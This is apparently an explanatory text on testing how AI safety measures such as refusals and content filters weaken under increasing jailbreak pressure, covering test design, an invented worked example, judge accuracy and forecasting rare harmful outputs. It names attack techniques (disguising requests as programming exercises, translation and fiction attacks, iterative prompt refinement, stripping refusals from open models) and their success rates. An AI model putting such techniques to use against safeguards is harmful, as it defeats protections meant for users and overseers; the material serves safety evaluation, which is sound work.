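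Whenever somebody releases a more capable open model, attackers can remove its refusals and use it against older models that are already deployed. If the best available attacker improves from 62% to 75% on the exam, the formula predicts that the ASR against a target scoring 75% will rise from 14% to 31%, even if the target and its safety measures stay the same.

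## How should a test be designed so that a cliff would show?

Testers can easily miss a cliff that lies between two of the stress levels they tried, or beyond the highest one. Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they study how a drug's effect depends on the dose, and their basic method also suits safety measures. They give several doses, from none to more than anybody would normally take, and measure the same response at each. For a safety measure, a dose is one level of stress, such as 100 attempts or ten hours of expert work.

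A test of this kind has six steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Choose a stress axis that real attackers could push along. The right axis depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts per behaviour on Llama 3.1 8B. With the self-checking prompt SAGE, disguising the request as a programming exercise raised the number of behaviours elicited from 7 to 67, and varying the wording of the disguised request made no clear further difference. With the filter Llama Guard 3, varying that wording raised the number from 13 to 57. A tester who increased only the variety of wordings would learn little about SAGE's weakness.
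2. Set doses across the whole range, from zero to more than the most determined attacker is likely to manage. Testers tend to stop where their budget ends and not where attackers would. Tenfold steps cover a wide range cheaply but leave a large gap below the top dose.
3. Include controls. Plain requests with no attack show how often the system fails at a dose of zero. The same attack on the same model without the safety measure shows whether a sudden rise comes from the defence giving way or from the attack getting better. Every other setting has to stay the same. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in set-up that papers often leave out. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt. If such a setting changes between two doses, the curve will appear to bend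 there.
4. Repeat each behaviour at every dose, and check that the attempts really differ. Zhang and colleagues' count of distinct answers, described earlier, catches repeats that are really one attempt. A low count is a warning and not proof of an error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same stock refusal every time.
5. Adapt the attack to the defence, with the same budget for the defended and undefended systems. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the queries within one attack aren't independent attempts. Testers who want independent attempts have to restart the whole attack several times.
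6. Add doses where the curve bends, using the same behaviours. Then check the bend on new behaviours, because anyone who looks for the steepest part of a noisy curve will find one.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new filter holds up against an attacker who keeps refining a prompt. The stress axis is the number of queries the attacker may use to refine the prompt for each behaviour. In this invented example, the developer chooses 100 behaviours and doses of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, then sends each refined prompt 20 times and has a judge score the answers.

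| Queries spent on refining | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter | Successful attacks that the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 1% | 97% |
| 100 | 62% | 3% | 95% |
| 200 (added) | 68% | 5% | 93% |
| 400 (added) | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| 700 (added) | 78% | 52% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 57% | 29% |

After the first four doses, the developer knows only that the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 3% to 57% somewhere between 100 and 1,000 queries. If the rise were a straight line, the ASR would be 21% at 400 queries and 39% at 700. When the developer adds doses at those two points, the ASR is 8% and 52%, so 44 of the 57 points of loss come between 400 and 700 queries. That interval covers 30% of the range from 10 to 1,000 queries on a linear scale and 12% on a logarithmic scale, so the filter has a cliff on either scale.

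The undefended model rules out a sudden improvement in the attack, because its ASR rises by only five points over the same stretch.

Next, the developer counts how many of the 20 answers succeeded for each behaviour.

| Successes out of 20 | Behaviours at 400 queries | Behaviours at 700 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 38 |
| 1–4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5–15 | 3 | 6 |
| 16–20 | 6 | 52 |

Most of the behaviours whose protection failed went from almost complete protection to almost none. At 700 queries, 94 of the 100 behaviours had fewer than five successes or more than 15. If every behaviour had a success rate of 52%, chance would put only about one of the 100 outside that range.

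Part of that split comes from the test design, because the filter always gives the same result for a given text, so 20 copies of one prompt mostly pass or fail together. The developer has to rerun the search from scratch to find out whether the 52 behaviours are weak or the attacker was lucky with them. If a second search breaks mostly the same behaviours, those behaviours need fixing. If it breaks a different half, an attacker who searches a few times can break nearly all of them.

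The full report should also give ASR@k for several values of k at every dose, because the ranking of systems can change as k grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B with up to about 1,000 answers sampled per request, but to more requests with larger samples.

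A test should report the severity of failures alongside each failure rate. In the example, 15 behaviours failed at least once at 400 queries and 62 at 700. If only 5 of the 15 and 21 of the 62 produced answers with usable detail, the stricter count still shows a cliff, but the harm at stake is about a third of what a reader would infer from the larger numbers.

The last item is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. Beyer and colleagues note that papers on defences often omit it, although it takes little work to measure, since each harmless request needs only one answer. If the filter blocks 2 of 500, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If a developer then lowers the threshold to push the cliff further out, they have to measure both curves again.

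### Two peaks, or too few attempts?

With one attempt per behaviour, every measured success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the histogram has two peaks whatever the true rates are. More attempts remove this false split slowly. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two thirds of behaviours still have a measured rate of 0% or 100% after two attempts, and 18% do after ten.

A false peak at zero is harder to remove. If every behaviour has a success rate of 5%, 60% of them will show no successes in ten attempts. Too few attempts can also hide two groups. If attempts never succeed on half the behaviours and succeed 3% of the time on the other half, ten attempts will produce no successes on all of the first half and 74% of the second, so most behaviours in the two groups will look the same.

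Angell and colleagues show how much of the peak at zero can disappear with repeated sampling. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, a judge model found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. On most of the requests that had seemed safe, Llama still failed, though rarely.

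Some of the rise may come from the judge wrongly flagging safe answers. With 10,000 answers per request, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mark 63% of safe requests as failures. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that on Olmo's answers, but it could err more often on Llama's.

The number of attempts Larsen recommends is enough to learn what a model usually does, but it can miss occasional failures. Larsen recommends one answer per request at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the most common label among 20 answers 92.5% of the time, with a match of 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1. But if a request succeeds one time in ten, its most common label is "refusal", and a single answer will match that label 90% of the time while missing the weakness.

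To test for two peaks, the tester can fit two models to the counts of successes, one with a single hump and one with two groups, and see which better predicts a second batch of attempts at the same behaviours. The Beta distribution has a peak at each end when both of its shape numbers are below 1, so a good Beta fit doesn't rule out two peaks. Statisticians also use the dip test, which measures how far a sample lies from the closest distribution with one peak. But the dip test treats each measured rate as exact, and ten attempts allow only eleven different rates, so the gaps between those rates can look like valleys between peaks.

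### When no attempt succeeds

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting an exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, with every ASR. With 75 successes on 150 requests, it runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For zero successes in n independent attempts, the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The 0.025 comes from using a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. The rough 3/n rule used earlier is one-sided, so it uses 0.05 instead.

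| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% |

The first row also applies to a tester who sends the same text 100 times to a model whose answers don't vary.

How the attempts are spread across behaviours also matters. If 100 attempts at one behaviour all fail, the success rate for that behaviour is probably below 3.6%, but the tester has learned nothing about the others. If one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen behaviours fails, the average success rate across all behaviours is probably below 3.6%, but attempts could still succeed every time on 3% of them. Making 100 unsuccessful attempts at each of the 100 behaviours wouldn't rule that out, because the tester would still have sampled only 100 behaviours.

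The bound covers only failures that the judge can recognise. If a judge catches 65% of harmful answers, a bound of 3.6% on flagged answers becomes 5.6% on harmful ones. The bound also holds only at the dose tested. In the worked example, a developer who stopped at zero queries would have seen 2,000 answers without a failure.

### Time to the first success

When each behaviour can break only once, the test should record how much stress it took to break it. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, let an automated attacker try up to ten plans against an AI agent for each harmful task and noted which plan succeeded first. Tasks where all ten plans failed stay in the data as "more than ten", which is better than dropping them or recording them as broken at the eleventh.

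The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical research, turns such records into a curve of the share still unbroken. It uses the survival formula given earlier for long conversations and estimates the chance of breaking at each time as d/n, where d is the number that broke at that time and n is the number that were unbroken and still being tested just before. Suppose 20 experts attack a system separately, five give up after ten hours, and three of the other 15 succeed at hour 12. The estimated share still unbroken after hour 12, S(12), is then 1 − 3/15, or 80%. Using all 20 experts would give 1 − 3/20, or 85%, as if the five who left had kept trying and failed. The method assumes that people who leave would have been as likely to succeed as those who stay, so it makes the system look too weak if experts give up because they are getting nowhere.

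Talokar and colleagues also sum the cumulative share of tasks broken at each plan into a single score. A high score means that tasks break early, but the score can't reveal a cliff. If 6% of all tasks break at each of ten plans, the score is 3.3. It is also 3.3 if 30% break at the fifth plan, 30% at the sixth, and none at the others. A tester looking for a cliff needs the curve of cumulative shares, or the chance at each plan that a surviving task breaks, which would jump in the second case.

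Hours are harder to count than plans. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers divided time into equal intervals and counted a participant as working during any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, but warn that participants may have overstated their hours. Such errors stretch or shrink the whole axis, so they affect where a cliff appears more than whether one appears.

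### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that answers a billion requests will receive some that no test set contained. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, is one way to forecast them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to the requests that come closest to producing harm.

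They first measure p, the probability that a given request produces the harmful output, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Then they take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

and follow it to rarer requests. If the line holds, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For instance, if the worst request in 100 has p = 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1%, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

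Jones and colleagues tested this with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous pieces of chemical or biological information, mostly on Claude 3 and 3.5 models. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts of the worst request missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal baseline. They were too low 34% of the time, and the baseline's were too low 72% of the time. (The baseline gives a bell curve to ψ, whereas Biroli's log-normal theory gives one to ln p, so this isn't a test of Biroli's theory.)

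The paper also reports that 72% of these forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

It did better in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst request in the test set would remain the worst.

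The line is fitted to only ten points, so it depends on which requests happened to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the number of requests they had tested. They also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt, which is false if an attacker learns from refusals.

The test may also miss a second peak in the scores. Suppose one request in 5,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model. A test set of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests. Among 100,000 real requests, about 20 will contain the phrase. The fitted line only extends the tail of the scores in the test, so it can't reveal a separate group beyond that tail. For the same reason, a forecast made at one dose doesn't show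 what will happen at a higher one.

### How often is the judge wrong?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One judge is a classifier trained for this task, and the other three are small general models prompted to act as judges.

| Judge | Flagged answers that were harmful (precision) | Harmful answers that the judge flagged (recall) |
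|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

Gao didn't refine the prompts or test frontier models, so better judges of the second kind surely exist. The spread is still a reason not to pick a cheap model and trust its verdicts.

For judges that flag too much, Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the precision. This can distort a degradation curve, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. About 45% of Gao's 596 answers were harmful, and the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At a low dose where only 2% of answers are harmful, the same error rates would produce a measured ASR of 17.5%. Multiplying by 83.5% leaves nearly 15%, so the start of the curve would look far too high and any cliff too shallow. It is better to solve the equation given earlier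 for the true rate:

true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The tester has to measure TPR and FPR, the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the judge flags, at several doses.

Judges are less reliable on answers from attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,642 answers that one judge model had flagged as harmful, from four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts fit its statement that higher harm ratings were rarer.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

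The collection contained only answers that one judge had already classed as harmful, so it lacked easy cases such as flat refusals. That result therefore doesn't show that judges do no better than chance in general. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's answers and on as few as 45% of the answers in one of Schwinn and colleagues' sets. A judge's accuracy on a standard set is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the output of a new attack.

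Which judge is stricter can also depend on the type of attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a classifier counted 94 of 150 translation attacks as successful, while a language-model judge counted 4. Of 150 attacks that used layers of fiction, the classifier counted none as successful and the language-model judge counted 56. Zhang and colleagues had two judges score the same 310,000 answers, and the judges agreed on 87.6% of them.

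Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, one flag gives a 22% chance that the behaviour really failed, five give 71% and twelve give 95%. But the errors aren't fully independent. On some behaviours, nearly all the judges consistently made the same mistake, so collecting more flags won't help there.

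A person has to read some of the answers. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 for each new attack or defence. If half of 100 flagged answers are harmful, the exact confidence interval for the judge's precision is 40 to 60%, which is narrow enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge but too wide to correct a small difference. In a test with many doses, human readers are best used to check answers from either side of an apparent cliff.

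### Should an attack have to succeed every time?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting an attack as successful only if all k evaluations judge it successful. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the rate didn't fall, so the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts. The test used only ten prompts, so these figures are rough.

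Setting the temperature to 0 is a simpler way to stop a judge from contradicting itself, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Requiring unanimity is also strict. If a judge has a 90% chance of flagging a harmful answer on each check, it would flag the answer on all ten checks only 35% of the time, while a majority vote over the same ten verdicts would almost always count it as harmful.

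Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the rule to the model's answers, accepting a prompt only if it draws a harmful answer every time. This measures how reliable an attack is, which matters to someone whose plan needs many answers. It would be a dangerous replacement for ASR@k, because an attacker who wants one answer needs only one success. Reported together, the two scores are more informative than either alone, as the three invented systems from earlier show. (All behaviours in A fail 10% of the time, ten in B always fail, and twenty in C fail half the time.)

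| Share of behaviours | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited at least once in ten attempts | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| Elicited in all ten attempts | practically 0% | 10% | 0.02% |

The gap between the rows is the share of behaviours with mixed results. It is zero for B because every behaviour there either always fails or never fails. A small gap that stays small as the number of attempts increases is therefore a simple sign of two peaks.

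### What does a fuller test cost?

The worked example needs 28,000 scored answers (seven doses × two systems × 100 behaviours × 20 attempts). Refining the prompts takes more queries, 482,000 if the developer runs a separate search for each dose. Running one search of 1,000 queries per behaviour and system, and saving the prompt at each stage, reduces that total to 200,000, and extra doses need no new searching. However, one lucky search then affects every later dose, so the developer should repeat at least some searches.

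For rare failures, Angell and colleagues found a way to manage with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They alter the model's activations to make it less safe, draw answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version of the model as in the original counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 answers per request, the researchers could estimate success rates of around 0.01%, which ordinary sampling would usually miss. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the risk if the altered version rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer the original would give.

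Forecasts can also help testers decide where to spend money. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. This led them to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the figure rose to 79%.

Beyer and colleagues argue for larger test sets but concede that small ones let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and that 50 requests can be enough to show that an attack breaks nearly everything. A cliff as large as the one in the worked example would also show up with 50 behaviours if the doses were in the right places.

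Cutting the number of doses is therefore a poor way to save money. With 20,000 scored answers, a developer could test 100 behaviours on the defended and undefended systems with 100 attempts at one dose, or with ten attempts at each of ten doses. The first plan measures low success rates much better, but only the second can show a cliff. With ten attempts per dose, however, a behaviour with no successes at a dose could still have a success rate of up to 31% there. A sensible compromise is to start with ten attempts at each dose across the range, then use any remaining money for more attempts at the doses just below the steepest part of the curve, where early failures would give the developer the most warning.
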